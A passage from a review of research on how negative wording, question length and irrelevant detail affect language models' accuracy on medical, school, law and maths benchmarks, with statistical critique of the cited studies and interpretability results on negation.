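The chatbots in the Thai study are now several generations old. *Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context* (Yao, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven somewhat later models, including GPT-4o and five models trained mainly on Chinese text, on all 600 questions of the 2023 Chinese medical licensing exam. The researchers asked the questions in Chinese between August and October 2024. Three doctors agreed that 59 of the questions were negative and 541 positive, which avoids the problems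 of using a word list to classify them.

ERNIE Bot, Kimi, Baichuan, ChatGLM and Llama 3 did worse on the negative questions, while ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Yi-large did slightly better. This is weak evidence of a general effect. If each model were equally likely to do better or worse, five or more of the seven would do worse about 23% of the time. A split this uneven would be even more likely by chance among models that share training data and answer the same questions.

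For the two best models, the published percentages are enough to work out the number of right answers:

| Model | Right answers to positive questions | Right answers to negative questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | 471 of 541 (87.1%) | 49 of 59 (83.1%) | −4.0 points |
| ChatGPT | 453 of 541 (83.7%) | 50 of 59 (84.7%) | +1.0 points |

Because there are only 59 negative questions, each difference has a margin of error of about 10 points. Baichuan is in the group that did worse and ChatGPT is in the group that did better, but they answered almost the same number of negative questions correctly. The results rule out a fall as large as 20 points for either model, but they don't rule out a fall of 5 points.

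Yao and colleagues also found that six of the seven models did worse on clinical cases than on questions about a single piece of medical knowledge. They report this comparison separately from the one on negative wording. If the negative questions were mostly short knowledge questions, as they were in the Spanish exam, the easier format could have hidden some of the accuracy lost to negative wording.

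### School exams in Sinhala

Larger gaps appear in SinhalaMMLU, a benchmark of 7,044 questions from Sri Lankan school exams written in Sinhala, one of the country's official languages. Pramodya, Nelki and colleagues (2025) searched the questions for four Sinhala expressions that mean "not compatible", "wrong" or "false", and compared the questions that contained one with the rest. The percentages suggest that about 245 questions contained one of these expressions.

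| Model | Negative questions | Other questions | Difference in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.4% | 67.7% | −9.3 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 59.6% | 62.9% | −3.3 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 32.7% | 42.4% | −9.7 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Chat | 25.3% | 41.8% | −16.5 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Chat | 24.5% | 37.1% | −12.6 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Chat | 22.5% | 26.0% | −3.6 | 0.82 |

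All six models did worse on the negative questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 9.3 points lower, which is unlikely to be due to chance because the margin of error with 245 negative questions is about 6 points. GPT-4o's was 3.3 points lower, which is within its margin of error.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell less on negative questions than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did, mostly because GPT-4o scored lower on the other questions. It answered only about three more negative questions correctly than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet Pramodya and colleagues describe it as the only model that maintained robust performance. GPT-4o's figures are also slightly inconsistent, because its overall accuracy of 62.95% is slightly higher than its accuracy on either group of questions.

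Llama's small drop is even weaker evidence of how well it handles negation. Most items have four or five options, so blind guessing would score between 20% and 25%. Llama scored close to that on the ordinary questions, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The two Qwen models scored well above that level on ordinary questions and fell to about the level of guessing on negative ones.

Part of each fall may come from harder material and a larger number of options rather than from negation. Questions for the oldest students usually have five options, while those for younger students have four. When Pramodya and colleagues removed one wrong option from the five-option questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 6.0 points and GPT-4o gained 5.5. If examiners use negative questions more often for older students, those questions would tend to cover harder material and have more options. Pramodya and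 colleagues don't adjust for school level or subject in this comparison.

Another common format in their data lists several labelled items and asks students to match them or choose the right combination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 57.5% of these questions correctly and 68.7% of the others. This 11-point gap is about as large as the one for negative questions, and a question can be in both groups. Without a regression or matched pairs, the reader can't tell how much of the gap comes from each feature.

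None of the models could work through the statements in writing before answering. The evaluators took the option with the highest probability for the open models and read the first token of the answer for GPT-4o and Claude. The results describe models from 2024 and earlier, under conditions that differ from how people use reasoning models today.

### Law exams and reasoning models

More recent results come from *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 340 law exams that the University of Zurich gave between 2016 and 2023. The questions are in German or English and cover mainly Swiss law. Each multiple-choice question presents two to five legal statements and asks which are correct or, in the negative form, which are incorrect. The options are combinations such as "i and iii". Fan and colleagues labelled the negative questions and compared models' scores on them with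 scores on the other questions, using a version with 16 options, where a blind guess is right 6.25% of the time.

GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026, had the highest overall accuracies on this version, at 52.5% and 52.4%. The other reasoning models scored between 23% and 44%. Among the models without a reasoning phase, the best large model was Llama 3.3 70B, at 26.1%, and the small ones scored between 7.5% and 21.4%.

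Every group of models did significantly worse on the negative questions:

| Group | Mean overall accuracy | Result on negative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (14) | 35.7% | Largest fall, but still ahead of the other groups |
| Large models (2) | 18.9% | Significant fall |
| Small models (5) | 14.1% | Significant fall, to about the level of guessing |

Fan and colleagues call the large drop in accuracy among reasoning models counterintuitive. One would expect a model that checks each statement in turn to be less likely to overlook the word "incorrect" in the question.

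Part of the explanation may be that reasoning models had more points to lose. Their mean accuracy of 36% was about 30 points above guessing, while the small models were 8 points above it. If negative wording halved the odds of a correct answer for every model, a model with 52% accuracy would fall to 35%, a loss of 17 points, while one with 14% would fall to 7.5%, a loss of 6.5 points. The small models lost the largest share of their advantage over guessing, practically all of it.

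Negative questions may also differ from the others in content. Fan and colleagues produced their 4,696 multiple-choice questions from only 398 original multiple-choice and 363 true/false questions, by recombining the statements. Many of the questions therefore share material, and a few difficult exams with negative stems could lower the score for the whole negative group. The models also did worse on questions in German and on questions about Swiss law. If negative questions are more common in those exams, some of the drop in accuracy comes from the language or the subject. The comparison covers only one feature at a time, so it can't separate these causes.

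Having to find an exception by elimination, however, is a less likely explanation here than it was for the potassium item, because the law questions require the examinee to judge every statement whichever way the question is phrased. Someone who judges each of four statements correctly with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, gets all four right with a probability of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, whether the question asks for the correct or the incorrect ones. A difference in accuracy between the two forms on the same statements would therefore be good evidence of a wording effect, but Fan and colleagues compared different statements.

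The format helps reveal when models overlook the negative wording. If statements i and iii are incorrect, a model that judges all four statements correctly but overlooks the negative will answer "ii and iv", the reverse of the correct answer. Four statements allow 16 combinations, so only one of the 15 wrong answers is the reverse. If the models' errors were spread evenly, about 7% would be reversals. A much higher share would suggest that the models know the law but miss the negative wording.

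Errors in the answer key could produce the same pattern. If a question asks for the incorrect statements but the key lists the correct ones, strong models would lose the point by answering properly, while weak models would still score at about the level of guessing. A researcher who finds many answers that are the exact opposite of the key therefore has to check the key before blaming the models. A more direct test is to take a question that a model answers correctly, insert or remove "not", and see whether its answer changes as it should.

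## What models do when "not" is added to a question

Exams rarely ask the same question with and without "not", but researchers can create such pairs by inserting a negation word into a question. They then give the model each version in a separate prompt and compare the answers.

### The paired design

To make a pair of questions, the researcher adds "not" to a copy of a question and keeps the fact, the options and the remaining words the same. Apart from random variation between runs, only the added word can explain a difference between the answers. Pairs can therefore support a causal claim about the effect of negation, unlike comparisons between different exam questions.

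Adding "not" also changes which answer is correct. NeQA, a set of two-option questions, deals with this by swapping the key. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, give this example:

> A beagle is not a type of _____?
>
> A. dog
> B. pigeon

Questions with and without "not" require almost the same knowledge, since anyone who knows that a beagle is a dog can answer either version. The score on the negative version also helps to distinguish ignorance from misreading. Suppose a model answers 90% of the positive versions correctly. It should get about 90% of the negative versions right if it handles "not" properly, and about 50% if it guesses. If it ignores "not", it repeats its earlier answers and gets only 10% right, because the correct answers are now reversed. A score far below 50% therefore suggests that the model has the knowledge but ignores "not".

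### Tests of models from 2022 and earlier

Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, had models complete sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a type of". They measured the weighted share of a model's top predictions that were known wrong completions, such as "painkiller". This share was 0.08 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and 0.17 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion. It was 0.20 for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The larger model did worse, and instruction training didn't help.

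Instruction training helped on most tests in which the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On one, accuracy rose from 53% for GPT-3 to 77% for InstructGPT. Truong and colleagues found in a small trial that ChatGPT did well on difficult examples, and they warn that their main findings may not hold for newer models.

NeQA won a prize in a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. People agreed with the answer key on 98% of a sample of its questions, so the questions were clear enough despite their odd phrasing. The smallest models scored about 50%, and many larger ones scored lower. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that small models can't handle the format, so they guess, while larger ones can answer the question but miss the negation.

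Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, put this into a formula:

accuracy on negative questions = q × s + (1 − q)(1 − s)

Here q is the model's accuracy on the original questions and s is the probability that it treats the negated question differently from the original. If s is 0.1, raising q from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers accuracy on the negated questions from 42% to 18%. If s is 0.9, the same increase in q raises it from 58% to 82%. So a model that learns more facts scores worse on the negated questions until it starts to respond to "not".

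The formula explains the direction of the trend better than the exact scores. It predicts 27% for the largest original GPT-3, which scored 33%, and 93% for the newest version tested, which scored 71%. The table shows how these scores changed when the prompt included solved examples, with or without written reasoning.

| Model | No examples | Solved examples | Solved examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
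| GPT-3, smallest | 54% | 51% | 48% |
| GPT-3, largest | 33% | 22% | 65% |
| Instruction-trained GPT-3, first large version | 31% | 9% | 89% |
| Instruction-trained GPT-3, third large version | 71% | 80% | 98% |

Each score is based on 100 questions, so the margin of error is up to 10 points. Zhang and colleagues also chose question sets on which larger models did better before "not" was added, which makes the decline easier to see. Even so, the first instruction-trained version went from 9% to 89% when its examples included reasoning, far too large a change to be explained by the margin of error.

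Wei, Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in Google's PaLM (*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, 2022). Its accuracy on NeQA was 46% with 8 billion parameters, 29% with 62 billion and 40% with 540 billion. The largest model's accuracy rose to 62% when it was given one solved example, and to 89% when the example included written-out reasoning.

Models also made this mistake on at least one ordinary exam-style question, an item in the widely used multiple-choice benchmark MMLU that begins "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from". According to *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), models with little training gave high probability to the option that would be correct without "doesn't", and the lowest probability to the correct one.

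The NeQA scores above come from models released in 2022 or earlier, and the best of these models scored 98% when its prompt included worked reasoning. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) still cites NeQA as a sign that current models struggle with negation.

### Repeated answers in 2026 models

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested much newer models on questions without answer options, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They took the original questions from six benchmarks: PopQA and RippleEdits for facts, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds for logical reasoning, and GQA and PTR for questions about images. A program wrote up to four negative versions of each question, using "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means".

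GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from OpenAI, then checked the 126,756 pairs. It removed those whose negative version was ungrammatical, was ambiguous, or did not negate the whole original statement, leaving 105,048 pairs. Most of the pairs removed for the last reason used "never", which adds a meaning about time, as in "What is never the capital of India?"

The main measure is the answer change rate:

answer change rate = correct original answers that change under negation / all correct original answers

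A model that answers "Madrid" to the original question has repeated itself if it also answers "Madrid" to the negative one, even in different words, and has changed its answer if it says "Paris". The rate leaves out questions the model got wrong in their original form, so not knowing a fact doesn't count as failing to understand "not".

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Answer change rate |
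|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B (text only) | 39.3% | 28.9% |
| OLMo 3-7B (text only) | 32.4% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% |

GPT-5.6 Luna repeated 52.0% of its earlier correct answers when the new question asked for something else, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated 39.7%. Larger Gemma models did better than smaller ones, the opposite of the early NeQA trend.

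The averages weight each benchmark equally, although PopQA has 37,426 pairs and SynthWorlds only 840. Both closed models had their lowest rates on SynthWorlds, at 31.6% and 34.9%. On the four text benchmarks alone, GPT-5.6 Luna averages 42.4% and Claude Sonnet 5 averages 54.8%.

A changed answer isn't always correct. If the question asks what a person's occupation is not, a model may replace "footballer" with "coach", but the person may have been both. When models changed their answer, the new one was at least from the same category, such as another city, in 87% to 98% of cases.

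GPT-5.6 Luna also graded the answers, including its own. Yoon and colleagues checked its grading against three human annotators on a sample of answers from Gemma 3-12B, and it agreed with the human majority about repetition in 100 of 102 cases. The study didn't have people answer the questions, so the rates don't show whether models repeat themselves more often than people would.

### Why models repeat confident answers

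Yoon and colleagues found that, on average, the higher the probability each of the six open models gave its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer when the question was negated. One would expect the opposite, with a model that gives a high probability to "Madrid" being especially good at ruling it out. The strength of the relationship varied between models.

Adding "not" seems to make the original answer less likely relative to the alternatives, but not always by enough to change the model's answer. If the log probability of "Madrid" is 3 higher than that of "Paris" in the original prompt, and "not" shifts the gap by 4 in favour of "Paris", the model answers "Paris". If "Madrid" had started 6 ahead, the same shift would leave it 2 ahead, and the model would still answer "Madrid".

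Models also tend to give the same replacement answer to many different negative questions. If that answer is "Paris", it is right for "What is not the capital of Spain?" but wrong for "What is not the capital of France?" Gemma 3-12B changed 34.2% of its answers when the original answer was also its usual replacement, and 53.2% when it wasn't.

### The mechanism inside the model

A language model processes a prompt in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons then transform the information at each token. The start of the answer depends on the information that has reached the last token of the prompt.

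Yoon and colleagues studied these components mainly in Gemma 3-12B. They ran both versions of a question, copied selected internal values from the original run into the negative run, and measured how far the model moved back towards its original answer. For "What is not the capital of Spain?", the process they describe runs as follows:

1. In early layers, information about the negation moves from "not" to the words that specify the kind of answer, "the capital of". It reaches the last token in the middle layers, and little of the effect comes directly from "not".
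2. Some attention heads normally use the word "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid". Under negation they attend to it less, which weakens the retrieval.
3. Other heads attend more to "the capital of". This strengthens the category, so cities in general remain likely answers.
4. Certain neurons favour particular members of the category, such as "Paris". They tend to favour similar candidates whatever the original answer was.

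In cases where the model had changed its answer, the researchers reset five attention heads and 256 neurons to their values from the original run. The model returned to its original answer in 56% of these cases. Its preference moved 35% of the way back, compared with 2% when the researchers reset randomly chosen components. The selected components therefore account for only part of the change.

Suppressing one answer and promoting another are also less separate than the four steps suggest. When the researchers doubled the effect of negation on the 256 neurons, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.3 and that of the alternative fell by 1.1, so the alternative became more likely relative to the original answer even though both became less likely.

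When the model repeats its original answer, the same changes occur but are weaker. In one important head, attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded and from 38% to 17% when it failed. Blocking what such heads retrieved and doubling the neurons' response to negation reduced repetition in a set of failures from 100% to 58%, so weak suppression explains some of the failures.

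There is less evidence that models repeat confident answers because they retrieve them more strongly. If this were the cause, the retrieval heads should support the original answer more in failures than in successes. The researchers didn't find this in any of the four models they examined, and in Gemma 3-4B the support was significantly weaker in failures. Models do tend to repeat answers they are confident in, but the cause could lie elsewhere in the model.

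Extra training removed most of the repetition. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B to shift its preferences further when it was more confident in its original answer. The answer change rate rose from 58% to 97% on PopQA, the source of the training questions, and from 47% to 85% on the other five benchmarks. Accuracy on the original questions hardly changed, so the model didn't need to learn new facts to stop repeating its answers.

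### A second account of the failures

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". It used 648 pairs of positive and negative sentences, built from 162 questions. Each pair had two possible next words, one correct for each sentence. The models gave the correct word the higher probability in 92% to 97% of the positive sentences, but in only 45% to 58% of the negative ones, where guessing would give 50%.

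In 95% to 98% of pairs, adding "not" or a similar word made the models more likely to give the correct answer to the negative version relative to the other answer, but often not by enough to make it the more likely of the two. A test that records only the final answer does not detect these partial shifts.

Zhou and colleagues compared two ways a model might handle a phrase such as "not a gas". It could suppress words related to gases, or it could construct a representation of the whole phrase that favours "solid" and "liquid". They found both processes in Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with construction more prominent. In Llama, the promoted words included some related to the negated phrase in over 80% of examples, while the suppressed words included some related to the original concept in over 30%. The test was lenient, since an example counted if even one related word was among the top ten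 in any of nine layers.

The researchers attribute the wrong answers to attention in later layers, which follows simple word associations. After "an animal that cannot fly is a", it promotes "bird" because the word often occurs near "fly". When they disabled attention at the last token from a chosen layer onwards, Llama's accuracy on negative sentences rose from 51% to 68%, and Mistral's from 45% to 66%. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers report results for whichever layer worked best for each model on those same questions.

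In both accounts, information about "not" first reaches the words it applies to and then the end of the prompt, where the model weakens one answer and strengthens others. Both groups also find that models which answer wrongly have still registered the negation. Zhou and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to a separate shortcut that overrides a reasonably capable process for handling negation, whereas Yoon and colleagues attribute them to the process itself, which is either too weak or favours the answer it should exclude.

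The two studies also differ on where the new answer comes from. In the May study, the model builds a meaning for "not a gas", while in the October study it defaults to an answer it tends to give for that category. The choice of questions may explain part of this difference. Something that isn't a gas is usually a solid or a liquid, but "not the capital of Spain" doesn't suggest any particular city. The same model could use both processes and fail in both ways.

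### From open questions to exam items

"What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question because almost any city is a correct answer. A person might take "not" for a slip and say "Madrid", and a model trained to be helpful might do something similar. "Not" looks more like a mistake when the fact is better known, so reading it as a slip could also explain why models repeat confident answers. Yoon and colleagues used a model to check their questions but told it to ignore whether the questions sounded natural, and their experiments don't rule out this explanation.

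Exam questions have features that could make negation easier or harder for a model to handle. They conventionally have one intended answer among the options, so a model has less reason to treat "except" as a slip. But the model must choose the correct option, not just change its answer. In the item about drugs that raise potassium, it must pick amlodipine, and a drug it would usually name is no use if it isn't among the options. If the model overlooks "except", three options fit the question, so there is no single original answer for it to repeat.

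Results from real exams suggest that models overlook negation much less often on them than in the paired test. On the Chinese licensing exam, GPT-4o answered 50 of 59 negative questions correctly in 2024. A model that overlooks "not" normally gets the question wrong, so GPT-4o could have overlooked it on only about nine questions, or 15%. GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, repeated 52% of its answers in the paired test. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how many negative exam questions a model will misread.

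The form of negation also matters. Exams often use "except" or "incorrect", but Yoon and colleagues used neither. They also dropped a version that asked for an incorrect option, which was closer to an exam instruction than the four versions they kept. On NeQA, Zhang and colleagues found no clear decline in accuracy as models got larger when the negation was a prefix, as in "unable", or part of a verb, as in "cannot".

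A researcher could adapt the paired design to exams by turning each option into a yes-or-no question, but the way those questions express negation can also affect accuracy. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions about what follows from statements with words such as "probably". Accuracy differed by up to 64 points between questions that had the same meaning but expressed negation differently. "Is it incorrect that ...?" and "Is it not correct that ...?" are logically equivalent, but the second can sound like an invitation to agree.

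Most of the models also tended towards one answer, "yes" or "no", whatever the question. If adding "not" changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no", the accuracy of a model that always answers "yes" falls from 100% to zero, even though the negation has no effect on its answers. Hasan and colleagues therefore calculate each model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", and report the lower figure. By this measure, only 9 of the 29 models did better than chance.

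It is also unclear how much the results apply to models that reason before they answer. Both Yoon and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues describe mechanisms that produce an answer directly after the prompt, without written reasoning. Yoon and colleagues don't state whether reasoning was switched on for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, so the rates for these two models may not reflect what they can do when they reason first.

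Written reasoning lets a model list what is true and then pick the exception, and it helped on NeQA. But in the Swiss law exams, reasoning models lost more points on negative questions than other models, though those questions also differed in content. To test whether reasoning removes the effect of "not" in exams, researchers would need to give a model matched pairs of questions with reasoning on and off.

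## Question length and irrelevant detail

The effect of question length is harder to isolate than the effect of negation, because a longer question usually differs in more than its word count. To test negation, a researcher can insert "not" and leave the rest of the question unchanged.

### What makes a question longer

An examiner could lengthen the item about the 70-year-old woman and her four drugs in several ways. If the item now asks which drug she should stop, the stem has to add that her potassium level is too high, because without that fact no option is clearly the best. Describing the tall, narrow T waves on her heart tracing instead would add a reasoning step, because the examinee would have to infer the high potassium. A sentence about her cataract operation five years ago would add irrelevant detail. Writing "which of the drugs that appear in the list below would be the most likely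 to bring about an increase in" instead of "which of them is most likely to raise" would add only wordiness.

Needed facts and extra steps change what a question demands, so only irrelevant detail and wordiness, which usually don't, can produce a wording effect. A word count does not distinguish between these four sources of length. Longer questions can even be easier, since a fuller case history may contain more clues. In the Spanish residency exam, candidates did best on case histories without images, which had the longest stems.

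### Length and accuracy on medical exams in 2023

*Sailing the Seven Seas* (Alfertshofer, Hoch and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT in June 2023 on 300 questions from each of six countries' medical exams. Mean question length ranged from 194 characters in India to 726 in the United States. Length and accuracy were significantly correlated in only two of the exams, with rank correlations of −0.178 for Italy and −0.115 for France. The Italian questions that ChatGPT got wrong averaged 336 characters, and those it got right averaged 296.

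The French result is weak evidence. Its p-value is 0.046, and if length made no difference in any country, six tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 26% of the time. The French exam also has questions with several correct options, and the researchers gave credit only when ChatGPT found them all. ChatGPT got credit for 22% of the French questions and 73% of the Italian ones, although the French questions were only slightly longer. The results from the other four countries don't show that length is harmless either, because a sample of 300 questions can't reliably distinguish a correlation weaker than about 0.11 from zero.

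A larger study, *Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT’s Performance in 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions* (Alfertshofer, Knoedler and colleagues, 2024), used 3,000 practice questions for the US medical licensing exam from the study platform AMBOSS. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, answered 57.7% of them correctly in May 2023. Its accuracy was slightly lower on longer questions (rank correlation −0.076, p < 0.001).

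The small p-value reflects the number of questions, not the strength of the relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in ranks that length accounts for:

(−0.076)² = 0.0058, or about 0.6%

The questions GPT-3.5 answered correctly averaged 1,304 characters and those it got wrong averaged 1,346, a difference of about seven words. In a random pair with one question from each group, the one it got wrong would be longer about 54% of the time. AMBOSS's difficulty rating had a correlation of −0.285 with correct answers, which corresponds to 8.1% of the variance, about 14 times as much as question length.

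Even this small relationship may not be caused by length, since harder questions may also be longer. Specialty and difficulty were significant factors in the paper's multivariable analysis, which gives no figure for length. Alfertshofer and colleagues suggest that unnecessary information overloads the model, and advise examiners to add inessential details to make exams more "AI-proof". Their data can't support this advice, because they counted characters without recording which details were inessential. The counts are also uncertain. The US questions in both studies came from the same AMBOSS collection, yet their mean length is 726 characters in one study and about 1,320 in the other, so the researchers probably counted different parts of the questions.

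Other exams don't show a consistent pattern either. Kaewboonlert and colleagues found a significant effect of length for only one of four chatbots after adjusting for how difficult the questions were for humans. Accuracy on the Swiss law exams did not fall steadily as questions got longer, and a study of 2,351 US-style questions, covered in the next section, found no effect of length.

### Sixteen models on the Polish licensing exam

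Stronger correlations appear in Bean, Korgul and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?*, which the researchers later extended to models from 2024. They tested 16 models on 874 questions from the Polish medical licensing exam, each with five options. For each model they fitted a separate logistic regression with the natural logarithm of the word count as its only predictor:

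ln(odds of a right answer) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(words)

The regression uses the logarithm of the word count, so doubling the length multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2 to the power of β₁, whatever the starting length. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, β₁ was −0.46, and 2^−0.46 = 0.73. If accuracy were 75%, the odds would be 3, and doubling the length would lower them to 2.18, which gives an accuracy of 2.18/3.18, or about 69%.

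The table shows the same calculation for the 12 models with published coefficients, starting from each model's overall accuracy. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Model | Accuracy | Coefficient β₁ | Predicted accuracy at twice the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | −0.28 | 81% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 79.3% | −0.20 | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.7% | −0.46* | 69% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74.6% | −0.46* | 68% |
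| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.3% | −0.48* | 67% |
| Med42 70B | 72.3% | −0.41* | 66% |
| Phi 3 Medium | 67.6% | −0.71* | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4% | −0.57* | 55% |
| PaLM 2 | 62.9% | −0.37* | 57% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 61.6% | −0.39* | 55% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51.0% | −0.13 | 49% |
| Meditron 70B | 47.9% | −0.16 | 45% |

All twelve coefficients are negative, and eight are significant. The two best models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, show no significant effect, and Bean and colleagues conclude that these models improved partly by handling longer questions better. But the two weakest models, Llama 2 and Meditron, show no significant effect either.

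GPT-4o's result also doesn't rule out a sizeable effect. Its coefficient of −0.28 was not significant, so the standard error must be at least 0.28/1.96 = 0.14. The 95% confidence interval therefore extends at least as far as −0.56, which is more negative than the estimate for Gemini.

The regressions don't adjust for how hard people found the questions, although the exam authority publishes data on this. Suppose a model answers 78% of an exam's one-step, 60-word questions correctly and 72% of its two-step, 120-word questions. A regression on word count would give a coefficient of −0.46, the same as Gemini's, even if the extra step caused the whole difference in accuracy.

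The Polish results cover models from 2024 and earlier, which also had to answer with a single letter and couldn't work through a long case in writing first. This probably made long questions harder than they would be for a model that reasons before answering.

### One irrelevant sentence

Experiments can separate the causes by adding text to a question without changing its answer. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, using 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. One example states that Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and asks for Jessica's age. The researchers inserted a sentence saying that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica, which does not change the answer of 24.

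They tested two OpenAI models from 2022. One of them, code-davinci-002, solved 95.0% of the original problems when its prompt included a worked example, but only 72.4% of the versions with an added sentence. The loss depended on what the sentence was about:

| Added sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 95.0% |
| Unrelated to the problem, such as someone's shoe size | 80.7% |
| On the same topic as the problem | 63.1% |

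Both kinds of addition were a single sentence, so length is unlikely to explain the gap of almost 18 points between them. Sentences about people connected to those in the problem also lowered accuracy more than sentences about strangers.

Much of the lost accuracy could be recovered. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 answers was correct for 99.7% of the problems, so the model was usually able to solve the longer problems but did not do so consistently.

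Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so almost any change to the text would have lowered accuracy a little. This selection exaggerates the fall in accuracy from 95.0%, but it doesn't explain why sentences on the same topic lowered accuracy more than unrelated ones.

Another objection is that the added sentences can be strange. The sentence about Claire's father, for example, implies that he was 14 when she was born. *DAGGER* (2026), which tests models on mathematics problems in Bangla, criticises earlier work for inserting random or unrelated sentences. Its own additions give numbers for the same kind of object but for a different person or situation, as a real problem might. The criticism applies more to the sentences about shoe sizes than to those on the same topic as the problem,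 which lowered accuracy the most.

Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also made children, and even some adults, worse at solving problems. A drop in a model's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model is more easily distracted than the students the exam was written for.

### Irrelevant clauses compared with extra steps

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of adding useful and useless clauses to questions. If length itself lowered accuracy, both kinds should do about the same harm. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers.

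Researchers made a set of math problems harder by adding one or two clauses that change the calculation and usually require extra steps. For example, they added a lower price after 25 minutes to a problem about the cost of a phone call, and then a discount for bills above $10. For another set, called GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, someone picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

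| Model | Standard version | One needed clause added | Two needed clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |

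Every model in the table lost more accuracy from the irrelevant clause than from two needed ones. The difference is clearest for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, whose accuracy fell 15 points with the irrelevant clause and did not change with the two needed ones. Chance would not explain a drop that large, because the margin of error is only about 10 points even if we count all 50 versions of a template as one item. The weaker models lost accuracy in both cases, so simply correlating their accuracy with question length would mix the effects of harder reasoning and distraction.

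But some of the irrelevant clauses are ambiguous. In one problem, which gives the prices of loaves and muffins, the task is to find how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, the difference for the whole purchase. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might do the same, since the donation sounds like a condition and the question gives no other reason to mention it. When a clause is ambiguous, the versions with and without it are different questions, so the drop in accuracy isn't a wording effect.

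Other errors are harder to defend. In one problem, the solver must work out what Liam should pay for school supplies at today's prices, and is also told that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview reduced it by 10%. Testing people on the same problems would help show how much of the overall loss in accuracy comes from ambiguity.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined the claim that new names and numbers alone lower accuracy on the benchmark. Only 8 of 20 models showed a significant change, and larger numbers in the new versions than in the original GSM8K problems accounted for half of those cases. The researchers left out the problems with irrelevant clauses, so their analysis doesn't explain the drops in the last column of the table.

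### Padding with up to 3,000 tokens

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, tested the effect of longer additions to a question. They wrote 300 true-or-false questions that a model can answer only by combining two facts. In one, Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, and the model has to say whether Samantha is younger than Julian. They then padded the text to as many as 3,000 tokens. The average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, fell from 92% to 68%. Guessing would score 50%, so the models lost more than half of their advantage over guessing.

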